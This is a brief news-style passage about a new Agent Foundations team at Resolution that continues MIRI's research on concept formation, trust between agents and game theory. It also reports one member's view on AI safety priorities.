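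Resolution also has a team that continues MIRI's line of work. Its members are Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. They are working on how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory. The project on trust builds on Demski and colleagues' work on tiling.

In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that this research, like most work on AI safety, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. He generally considers efforts to delay or stop the race towards superintelligence more important. The team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up its research, but he isn't sure how much AI will help.
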